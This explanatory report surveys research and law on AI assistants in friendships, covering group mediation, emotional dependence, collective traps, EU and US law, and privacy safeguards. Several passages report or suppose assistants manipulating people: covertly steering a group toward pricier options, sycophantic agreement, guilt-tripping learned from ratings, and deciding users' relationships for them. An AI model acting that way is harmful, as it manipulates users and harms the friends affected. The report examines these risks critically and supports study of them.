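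In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak or argue against an early consensus. It had not seen the candidates' ratings, so it didn't know the right answer. In some groups it wrote to each person privately, and in others to everyone at once. Of the 46 groups without an assistant, 15 agreed on the best candidate, compared with 26 of the 46 where it wrote privately and 26 of the 46 where it wrote to everyone.

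The two versions seem to have helped in different ways. With the public assistant, people revealed more facts only they had about the best candidate, an average of 2.3, compared with 1.7 in groups without an assistant. With the private assistant, they repeated facts that everyone knew roughly half as often. People rated the public version more favorably. This conflicts with earlier research cited in *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), which found that private prompts were more effective and better received.

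Córdova and colleagues compared the assistant with no help, not with a human chairperson. Their participants were also strangers who earned a bonus if all three chose the best candidate, which gave them a reason to share what they knew. Dev, by contrast, may have a good reason not to tell his friends what he can afford.

A less neutral assistant could use the same tools to steer a group. If it argued against an early consensus only when the friends were leaning toward a cheap cottage, it could sell more hotel rooms without lying. The friends might not notice, because each objection would look like a sensible attempt to make them reconsider.

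### Finding common ground

An assistant can also help people who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. In small groups, each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model then drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and returned the winners. People voted on these statements and criticized the favorite, and the system wrote new versions.

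The researchers also trained and paid human mediators to write group statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two-thirds of the time.

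Groups became less divided after using the machine, but groups whose members only exchanged opinions did not. On controversial issues, different groups tended to move in a similar direction. A biased mediator could cause this, but Tessler and colleagues concluded that bias in the AI didn't explain it. They measured people's views immediately before and after the discussions, so the change may not have lasted.

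*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the machine, explains that rankings make it harder to gain influence by exaggerating. But rankings don't record how badly an option suits someone. In the friends' holiday example, Ana, Ben and Chloe would rank the hotel above the cottage, so the hotel would win three to one even though Dev can't afford it. His written criticism might help, since the machine gave minority views more than proportional weight when it revised its statements. The essay also warns that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less say in the result.

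Other critics worry about what people lose when a machine finds agreement for them. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) objects that neutral mediators blend the other side's views into a bland summary, which does little to build empathy. It proposes an agent that speaks for the absent side instead. A mediator could find the four friends a holiday that everyone accepts without Ana, Ben or Chloe learning that Dev is short of money. Dev may prefer it that way, but his friends would lose the chance to help him.

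## Do people come to depend on it, and can a group get stuck with it?

Four friends who let an assistant plan one holiday can easily plan the next one without it. If it has planned everything they do for three years, going back to doing their own planning will be harder, and hardest if only one of them tries. Dependence can take several forms, and the evidence differs for each.

Emotional dependence means needing the assistant's company or comfort, so that Ana is upset when she can't talk to it. Reliance for judgment means she lets it decide what she should think of Ben and do about him. Practical reliance means she keeps up with people through it, because it remembers birthdays, drafts her replies and arranges the dinners. A person can have one of these without the others. Someone who would never confide in a chatbot may still rely on one to remember his sister's birthday. Most of the research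 is about emotional dependence.

### A month with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

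The researchers did not assign how long people talked. The average was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who talked longer were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started. This is only a correlation, and something else could explain it. If a participant's boyfriend left her in the second week, for example, she would probably have felt lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for her first-week answers wouldn't account for the breakup.

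The randomized part of the trial is also hard to interpret. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the voices also made people use it for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text. At six minutes a day, the comparison therefore matches unusually keen text users with average users of the expressive voice, which undoes part of the randomization. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month is better or worse for people than not using it.

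A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined how people used ChatGPT of their own accord. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or affection, and no person read them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and received 4,076 replies to a survey. They didn't assign people to different ways of using ChatGPT in this part of the work, so all of its findings are correlations.

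Most people's conversations were neutral or practical. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority did. Changes to its voice or personality also upset heavy users slightly more. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem affecting one in a thousand would have affected over 400,000 people and barely changed the averages.

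### Liking it less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial of chatbots that differed in how much they acted like a friend. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B to make its replies warmer or colder. At the warm end, it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people to have a single conversation.

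After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But when each week's conversations ended, people with warm versions reported feeling 6 points sadder on average than people with cold ones, and this difference grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues relate this pattern to research on addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

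People became most attached to moderately warm versions, since extreme warmth put them off. Commercial models seem to be moderately warm too, so this isn't very reassuring. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 on a scale from 0 (the unmodified Llama) to 1 (the warmest version).

What people talked about affected their reliance on the chatbot more than its warmth did. The researchers counted people as more reliant if they wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Warm versions raised reliance by 2.7 points. Talking about emotional and personal matters instead of British politics raised it by 8.6 points, and the gap between topics widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. Part of this gap is expected, since a conversation about tax policy gives people little advice to act on. Still,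 Ana might come to rely on even a fairly cold assistant if she keeps asking it about Ben.

### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people choose them?

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Among respondents, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

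If 93% of the young people have a strong in-person friendship and 33% use AI as a companion, at least 26% must be in both groups. So at least three-quarters of those with an AI companion also have a strong friendship in person, though they may still be lonelier than other people their age.

Their loneliness could have led them to AI, and this alone would produce the pattern in the survey. Suppose that one young person in five is lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others use an AI companion. If the companions have no effect on loneliness, a third of users are lonely, compared with 14% of non-users. Even if the companions ended loneliness for a fifth of their lonely users, 27% of users would still be lonely, nearly twice the rate among non-users. The researchers say they can't tell from their findings whether loneliness leads to AI use or AI use leads to loneliness.

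Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company, but using chatbots did not predict feeling less connected. More chatbot use did predict more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that loneliness leads people to chatbots, and more surprising that chatbots may in turn make them lonelier. The second effect is less certain because it didn't appear on the broader and more stable measure of social connection.

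Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured that time and chatbot use in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which led to the other. An earlier study from the same laboratory, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), found lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions.

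Other studies have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and three colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person. In a week-long experiment in the paper's 2024 preprint, people who sent the chatbot more messages had a larger drop in loneliness, but Fang and colleagues found that heavier users ended up lonelier. People in both studies chose how much to write, so neither correlation shows how writing more would affect someone's loneliness.

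The results are easier to reconcile if chatbots bring brief relief but do harm over the longer term. Li and colleagues describe the reductions in such studies as momentary. A conversation with an assistant could cheer Ana up on a Tuesday night but take up the hour when she would have called Chloe.

### Letting it decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines reliance on an assistant's judgment. The researchers, two of whom (out of four) worked at Claude's maker, Anthropic, used software to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", a risk that the conversation would lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values.

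Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, Claude labeled other people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote one romantic message after another, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. Users seem to have sent these messages mostly unchanged and come straight back for the next one. Some people regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". The people who received the romantic messages probably didn't know that software had written them.

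We can't work out how many people run into trouble from the rate per conversation alone. Someone who asks about relationships ten times a week has 520 such conversations a year. If each carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a severe case, the chance of at least one that year would be about 41%. For most people the real figure is probably much lower, because a few vulnerable users are likely to account for many of the cases.

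The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next or what they value. Handing over a task isn't always a loss. Sharma and colleagues point out that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered if she has GPS. But if Ana loses the ability to work out whether she owes a friend an apology, she will also find it hard to tell whether the assistant's advice fits her own values.

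Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others, so training on ratings may encourage this kind of reliance. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with such potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but this might only be because different people were leaving feedback.

### Two weeks without an assistant

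Most people who want an AI assistant already have one, so it is getting harder to study what happens when people start using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead studied what happens when people stop. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of whom used it most often for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up all AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants were still using their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

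Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, felt more supported and interacted with more people in person. The effect on loneliness was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The difference was somewhat larger two weeks after the experiment ended. People's mood, broader well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

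When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% of responses described little or no change. About 19% described seeking out more contact, and 8% mentioned asking people for things they would normally have asked AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. If Ana asks her assistant how long to roast a chicken, she gets an answer faster than she would from Chloe, but Chloe doesn't hear from her. A useful assistant can therefore reduce contact between friends even if it never flatters or manipulates anyone.

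The experiment measured only the people who gave up AI, not the relatives they called. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all had said beforehand that they would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depend on it most. Only 74% of the one-day group finished, compared with 86% of the two-week group, who stood to earn much more. If those who dropped out of the one-day group were busy seeing friends, the people who remained would make that group look lonelier than it was. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

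In the trial's two-week group, 214 of the 306 people finished the study and gave up AI completely, for a bonus of $80. This suggests that most regular users who are willing to try can manage without an assistant for two weeks. Loneliness fell most among those who had been using ChatGPT the longest, while their daily minutes of use made no difference. This may be because an assistant gradually becomes part of people's routines, including routines that used to involve other people.

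Zhao and colleagues did not separately test reminders, drafted replies or planning, which might have the opposite effect. A reminder to answer Ben may lead to a conversation Ana otherwise wouldn't have had, and she might be lonelier without it.

### When leaving alone is worse than staying

The people in that experiment stopped using assistants one at a time, while their friends presumably carried on. For a product that people use together, this can be the worst way to stop. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this problem with TikTok and Instagram. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want, or would pay, for different groups of people to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers could determine what they were paid and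 whether they had to quit. "Everyone" here means all the participating students at their university:

| Average amount | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would have to receive, to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Users would have to receive, to quit when everyone else was quitting | $40 | $36 |
| Users would pay, for everyone including themselves to quit | $28 | $10 |
| People without an account would pay, for everyone to quit | $67 | $39 |

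The average TikTok user would have to be paid $59 to be the only one to leave, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. For that user, being on TikTok with everyone else is therefore $59 better than being the only one off it, but $28 worse than nobody being on it. Together, these amounts make being the only one off TikTok $87 worse than nobody being on it. The equivalent total for Instagram is $57.

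The $59 would show that TikTok makes its users better off if people who don't use it neither gained nor lost from it, as economists usually assume. But Bursztyn and colleagues call the situation a product market trap, in which people would prefer that a product did not exist but rationally use it because being left out is worse. Users most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. Not everybody was trapped, but 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's would have been better off if the app did not exist. The version published in 2025 reaches the same overall conclusion.

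On average, the students gave the mass deactivation of Instagram only about a 45% chance of going ahead, so they may not have taken the offer entirely seriously. But those who thought it more likely valued the apps even less. In the same experiment with map apps, students did not want everyone to give those up, so the results for TikTok and Instagram don't just reflect a general dislike of technology companies or the wording of the questions.

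Extending this to assistants is an inference, because the experiments were about social media. Suppose the four friends plan everything through a shared assistant, and each of them would be 2.5 points better off if nobody used it, because they would have more privacy and talk to each other more. Suppose also that anyone who leaves loses 1 point for every friend who still plans through the assistant, because she hears about things late and has to ask what was decided. With these invented figures, the costs compared with nobody using it are:

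| Friends who leave together | Cost to each who leaves | Cost to each who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

No one leaves alone, even though all four would prefer to be without the assistant. If two leave together, they are better off than if they had stayed, and the other two will then want to follow.

It also matters who moves first, because each person who joins makes it harder for everyone else to leave. Suppose Dev is the only one who hasn't joined. He loses 3 points by staying out and 2.5 by joining, so he has a reason to join an assistant he would rather see disappear. If Ana leaves before he joins, she loses 2 points, because only Ben and Chloe would still be using it, but if she waits until after he joins, she loses 3.

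The friends are trapped only if the assistant makes them worse off on balance. An assistant that finds dates to meet and books trains may be more like a map app than like TikTok, in which case they would be glad to have it. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that they are trapped. If quitting alone already meant exclusion, people who gave up AI by themselves should have seen less of others, but they saw more of them. However, these people mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, and few of their friends were probably planning dinners through it in mid-2026.

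How much someone loses by not having an assistant depends on how the assistants communicate. If Ana's assistant suggests Thursday in an ordinary text message, Dev can answer it like any other text and loses little by not having an assistant. If the assistants agree on Thursday through a channel that only one company's products can use, he finds out afterwards. Bursztyn and colleagues give a similar example from messaging, where Apple shows texts from other companies' phones in green bubbles and some iPhone users look down on the people who send them. A company gains from making it less pleasant to go without its product, even if the product gets no better for its users.

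Four friends can quit together more easily than a university full of TikTok users, because they can agree to it over dinner. But if Chloe also uses the assistant to plan with her colleagues and family, she will probably keep it, and it may go on reading what the other three write to her. The friends may also be out of practice. If Chloe used to remember everyone's birthday and arrange the summer trip but hasn't done either for three years, somebody will have to take on that work again, and the first few months without the assistant could be worse than life before it.

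## Which laws and safeguards limit the harm?

Ben may want to stop a friend's assistant from reading his messages without waiting for all his friends to give up theirs. Suppose Ana connects an assistant to her messages, and Ben tells her and the company that he objects to it reading what he has written to her. He has an account with the same company, but he doesn't use Ana's assistant, and the terms he accepted for his own account presumably don't cover what Ana does with hers. There has been no data leak or deception. Whether he can stop the assistant depends mostly on where they live and whether he typed the words or said them aloud.

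### Ben's rights in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers nearly any computerized use of information about an identifiable person. That includes Ben's messages and any notes the assistant writes about him. But Article 2 exempts what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Planning a birthday or catching up on a group chat fits that description, so Ben probably has no claim against Ana.

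The exemption has limits. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a woman who had posted details about other members of her parish on a public website, and in *Ryneš* (2014) to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Ana would probably lose the exemption if her assistant posted a summary of the group chat online, or if she used the assistant for work. *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, an opinion piece in the Jerusalem Post, describes an executive whose assistant answers messages from colleagues, a board member, his lawyer, his children's school and a friend. The exemption might cover his messages with the friend and the school, but probably not those with colleagues.

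Ana's exemption doesn't cover the company. The GDPR's preamble says the regulation applies to those who "provide the means for processing personal data" for household activities. The company's duties to Ben depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which only follows someone else's instructions. If the company only ran the searches Ana asked for, it could argue that it was a processor. That argument is much weaker if the company has told its software to keep a page on each of her friends, or trains its models on her conversations, because Ana didn't choose those purposes.

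A controller needs a legal basis for using Ben's data. He hasn't consented, and the contract for the assistant is with Ana. That mostly leaves "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the company's and Ana's interests against his. The result depends partly on what he could reasonably expect when he wrote the messages, so the test is close to contextual integrity. A court in Cologne accepted this basis in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. But people expect strangers to read their public posts, and Ben didn't expect strangers to read his messages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rule explicitly allowing companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop AI, which would strengthen the company's position.

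Messages about health, sex, religion or politics have stronger protection, and a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing them. Years of messages between friends are bound to include some. An assistant can't identify them without reading them, so it is hard to see how it could search the whole archive and still follow this rule.

If the company relies on legitimate interests, Ben can object, and it must stop using his data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. He can also ask the company to give him a copy of his data or delete it, and it normally has a month to answer. But he has to know about the assistant before he can do any of this. Article 14 requires a company to tell people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A company whose assistants read billions of messages will probably claim this exception.

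Dev has no account, so he would find it harder than Ben to use these rights. The company could answer that it doesn't know which Dev in its users' messages he is. The GDPR doesn't require it to collect more data just to find out, though Dev could provide his phone number to help. Ben might not get everything either, because Ana's notes about him contain things she said in confidence, and his right to a copy must not override her rights.

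Ben has a fairly strong claim against a company that builds a profile of him, a weaker one against a company that only searches when Ana asks, and almost none against Ana. Consumer assistants are moving toward building such profiles.

### A ban on manipulation with a high threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To violate the ban, a system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

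The harm can fall on "another person", which gives contacts unusually strong protection. If an assistant manipulated Ana into cutting off contact with Ben, and he became seriously depressed, his illness would count as harm even though he had never used the assistant.

Most of the effects that researchers have measured, however, would fall well short of the Act's threshold of significant harm. A farewell message that keeps someone chatting for another minute and a half is manipulative but hardly causes that much harm, and neither does a sponsored e-book. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a year of small pushes could qualify in principle, but somebody would have to prove that the pushes caused the damage rather than the ordinary course of a friendship.

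Companies could also argue about the word "purposefully". According to the preamble, a company can break the ban without intending harm, but guilt-tripping that an assistant learned from users' ratings still seems less purposeful than guilt-tripping its maker asked for. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Loneliness, which may be the most important vulnerability here, isn't listed. A lawyer might argue that it counts as a social situation, though the preamble's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities.

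### Recording laws in the United States

In the United States, Ben might turn to laws on recording. Federal law generally lets people record their own conversations, but about a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone in a private conversation to consent. In California, a person who is illegally recorded can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater.

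These laws could help Ben a good deal if Ana wore a listening pendant to dinner at her home in Los Angeles without telling him. They do much less to protect his texts, even very private ones, because anyone who sends a text knows that it will leave a record on the recipient's phone. A separate California provision forbids reading messages in transit without everyone's consent, but an assistant that searches Ana's archive reads them after they have arrived. An assistant that reads notifications as they appear comes closer to violating that provision, but probably still doesn't.

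It also matters whether a court sees the company as a tool that Ana uses or as an uninvited listener. *Ambriz v. Google* concerned Google's AI software for customer-service calls. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let the case go ahead because Google could allegedly use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. The ruling didn't decide whether Google had broken the law. But if other courts follow its reasoning, a company takes on a legal risk by reserving the right to train on Ana's conversations.

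Justin Brewer, the plaintiff whose position is closest to Ben's, sued the maker of the Otter meeting assistant in August 2025. He had no Otter account, and alleges that the assistant recorded him in somebody else's meeting and that the company used such recordings for training.

Even where the law clearly requires consent, products handle it differently. Chen and colleagues note that meeting platforms differ in how they notify people and get consent, and that guidance for wearable assistants may depend on the wearer to warn the people nearby. Ana would have to interrupt dinner to tell people about her pendant, and she might easily forget.

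### Laws on companion chatbots

New York has regulated AI companions since November 2025 and California since 1 January 2026. New York's definition covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Some personal assistants closely fit this description, but both states exclude some productivity and customer service tools, so a company can argue that a program that also books train tickets isn't a companion.

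The duties mostly concern suicide and users mistaking software for a person. New York and California both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and California requires one every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. Californians injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An early version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that provision.

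These laws do little to protect Ben. Ana already knows that her assistant is software, but Ben might not realize that a program wrote the apology on his phone, and the laws don't require anyone to remind him.

China's rules on human-like AI services deal more directly with friendship. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covers services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It would forbid providers from designing these services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, which would rule out the tactics some companion apps use to keep users from saying goodbye. The final rules may differ in detail.

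A ban on designing software to replace users' friends is easy to satisfy, because a company can truthfully say it never had that goal, even if its training rewarded that result. The draft would also require providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are. This might catch a problem the company didn't intend, but only by having the software watch users more closely. Providers would need separate consent before training on what users say, but that consent comes only from the user, even when the user is talking about someone else.

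### Eight states against OpenAI

American states are also trying to use their general consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about these risks.

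No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connects the suits to Meta's $18 billion settlement.

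The suits target ChatGPT's agreeableness, which privacy and recording laws don't cover. The states claim that OpenAI deceived consumers, and Ben isn't the consumer when Ana asks ChatGPT about him. But the states are also seeking penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. An order that made ChatGPT agree less readily would help Ben without requiring him to prove anything. Such an order would be awkward to write, because a judge can check whether a company has added a break reminder far more easily than whether its model agrees with people the right amount.

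### Technical safeguards that researchers have tested

Ben might not need a court if the assistant handled his words properly. Chen and colleagues looked for responses to each of the 118 cases of risk in their review. Researchers had built or tested a response for 32 cases (27%) and had only proposed one for another 70. The review found no response for the remaining 16.

These numbers don't measure how well the safeguards work, since the review counts any response that somebody has implemented and gives no effect sizes. They also cover more than privacy, because the 118 cases include assistants that interrupt people or mix up who is speaking. The review left out industry reports, so it may have missed safeguards that companies have built into their products.

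Researchers have tested keeping private memory separate from shared memory. If Ana privately tells an assistant planning a group holiday that she is angry with Ben, the software stores this in memory used only for her own conversations. It stores the dates everyone agreed on in the group's shared memory. Some systems also remove sensitive details before saving anything. These safeguards should be more reliable than telling a model to be discreet, because a model can't leak information that the software never gave it.

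Another safeguard limits the information an assistant can use based on who is in the conversation. In the strict version, the assistant can use an item of information only if everyone present is allowed to see it. This protects secrets, but makes the assistant less useful quickly as the group grows. If each of five people is allowed to see a random 80% of the items, only 0.8^5, or about 33%, are open to all five. Friends' permissions overlap more than this in practice, but the assistant would still have the least information to use in the biggest groups, where planning is hardest.

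Both safeguards were built for people who share an assistant. Ana's personal assistant keeps Ben's messages in her private memory, which she has every right to see, so neither safeguard would stop the assistant from reading them. The safeguards would help Ben only if the software also recorded that he wrote the messages and had some say over their use.

For devices that listen, researchers have tested filters meant to keep bystanders' voices from reaching the model, but some speech can still get through. If Ben speaks 5,000 words over dinner and the filter removes 95% of them (both figures are invented), the model gets 250, which could include his new girlfriend's name. Chen and colleagues also found no tested protection against confusing similar voices, which siblings may well have.

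A device that ignores Ben can't remind Ana what he wanted for his birthday. In one system in the review, her assistant asks his for the missing information, and his shares it only if Ben and Ana's relationship allows it. This gives Ben a real say through software that works for him. It doesn't help Dev, who has no assistant and would have to get one to protect himself from other people's.

### Apple's new permissions

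After the reports about Muse reading people's messages, Apple announced a change to what apps can do on a Mac. The change is part of macOS 27.3, which was still in beta testing on 4 December (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*).

Until now, one setting has let an app record the screen, send email and control every other app on the Mac. Apple is splitting it in two. The Accessibility setting will be for assistive technologies such as screen readers, whose makers can apply to Apple for special approval. Other apps that control the computer will come under a setting called System & App Protection Override. Hackett (2026) explains in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that a user could use this setting to let an assistant into Mail but not Messages. The split partly solves the problem that screen readers and AI agents need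 the same technical abilities, since Apple can now sort them by purpose.

Users can also make an app ask permission every time, and a sign in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that early testers couldn't dismiss the sign, and that one found it "super annoying" for apps he had already approved.

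Full Disk Access, which ChatGPT's Messages plugin needs, is getting harder to grant. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), the default button now has the user choose particular folders. To allow everything, she has to click a red button for each type of data and then enter her password. Tsai, a developer, complained in November that an app couldn't tell the system which folders it needed, so users had to work that out for themselves. By December, Apple had added Private Folders, which lets apps request specific folders. Tsai also wanted an option to let an app read data without being able to change it. Read-only access would protect Ana's files from being changed, but it wouldn't help Ben, who objects to the reading.

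The new rules apply only to new requests, so anyone who has already given an assistant full access doesn't have to decide again. They also don't change Android, where Muse read Signal messages through notifications. And they let Ana choose which apps and folders an assistant can access, but not which people's messages it can read. She can keep it out of Messages altogether, but she can't exclude Ben's messages, as he asked, while letting it read Chloe's.

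It is too early to know whether people will grant less access. The extra clicks should stop some people who would have agreed without thinking, but those who installed an assistant to search their messages will probably click through anyway.

### Testing a year of use instead of one reply

Neither permissions nor the usual tests of a model can reveal an assistant that takes Ana's side a little too often. Testers usually judge whether each reply is acceptable on its own, so they miss the harm that reasonable-looking replies can do together. Li and colleagues call this blind spot "trajectory neglect".

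One proposal is to test whole histories of use. Testers would vary how often a topic comes up, the order in which the user reveals things, the pauses between sessions, and whether memory is on. They would then check whether the assistant sounds increasingly certain about something that remains unresolved, brings up a weakness the user mentioned in another context, or keeps leaving out alternatives. The assistant should have the same memory settings and instructions as the product people use, because those can change how a model behaves over several sessions.

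A rough calculation shows why this takes so much data. Suppose a fair assistant would side with Ana in half of her quarrels, but hers sides with her in 60%. A tester would need about 194 independent quarrels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If Ana asked the assistant about four quarrels a week, that would take nearly a year, and the friendship might be over by then. A tester with simulated users could collect the same number in an afternoon.

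But tests with simulated users can only show what the assistant does. Li and colleagues warn that a simulated user's distress or dependence is not evidence about real people, so claims about harm need studies that measure people before, during and after they use the assistant. They also want companies to state what their evidence covers, including which settings they tested and for how long. Someone choosing an assistant could then see, for instance, that a company had tested its personal adviser only in single conversations.

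The proposal is a position paper and doesn't show that such testing would prevent harm. Long studies are also expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the amount of testing should match the assistant's role, so a tool for a single task would need much less than a personal adviser. That seems reasonable, but models now change every few months, and a company could replace an assistant before a year-long study of it finished. The best available compromise might be to combine shorter studies of each version with a longer one that follows users across updates.

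The proposed test also mostly measures outcomes for the user. Researchers could ask some of Ana's friends, with their agreement, how they were getting on with her, but that would be the only part of the test that took Ben's opinion into account.

Li and colleagues recognize that looking for harmful patterns in real use can itself become surveillance. To notice that a user has asked about the same person forty times, someone or something has to keep a record of the questions. They suggest collecting as little as possible, asking for consent and deleting records early. These measures partly conflict with the aim of finding harmful patterns, because records deleted after a month can't show a pattern that takes a year to appear.

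### Should every contact have to agree?

The most direct way to respect Ben's objection would be to require every contact's consent before an assistant reads their messages. For a private thread between two people, this is manageable. For a group chat, where everybody would have to agree, it soon stops working. If people decide independently, the share of chats an assistant could read would be:

| Chance that each contact agrees | Private threads | Chats with 5 others | Chats with 20 others |
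|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 0.1% |

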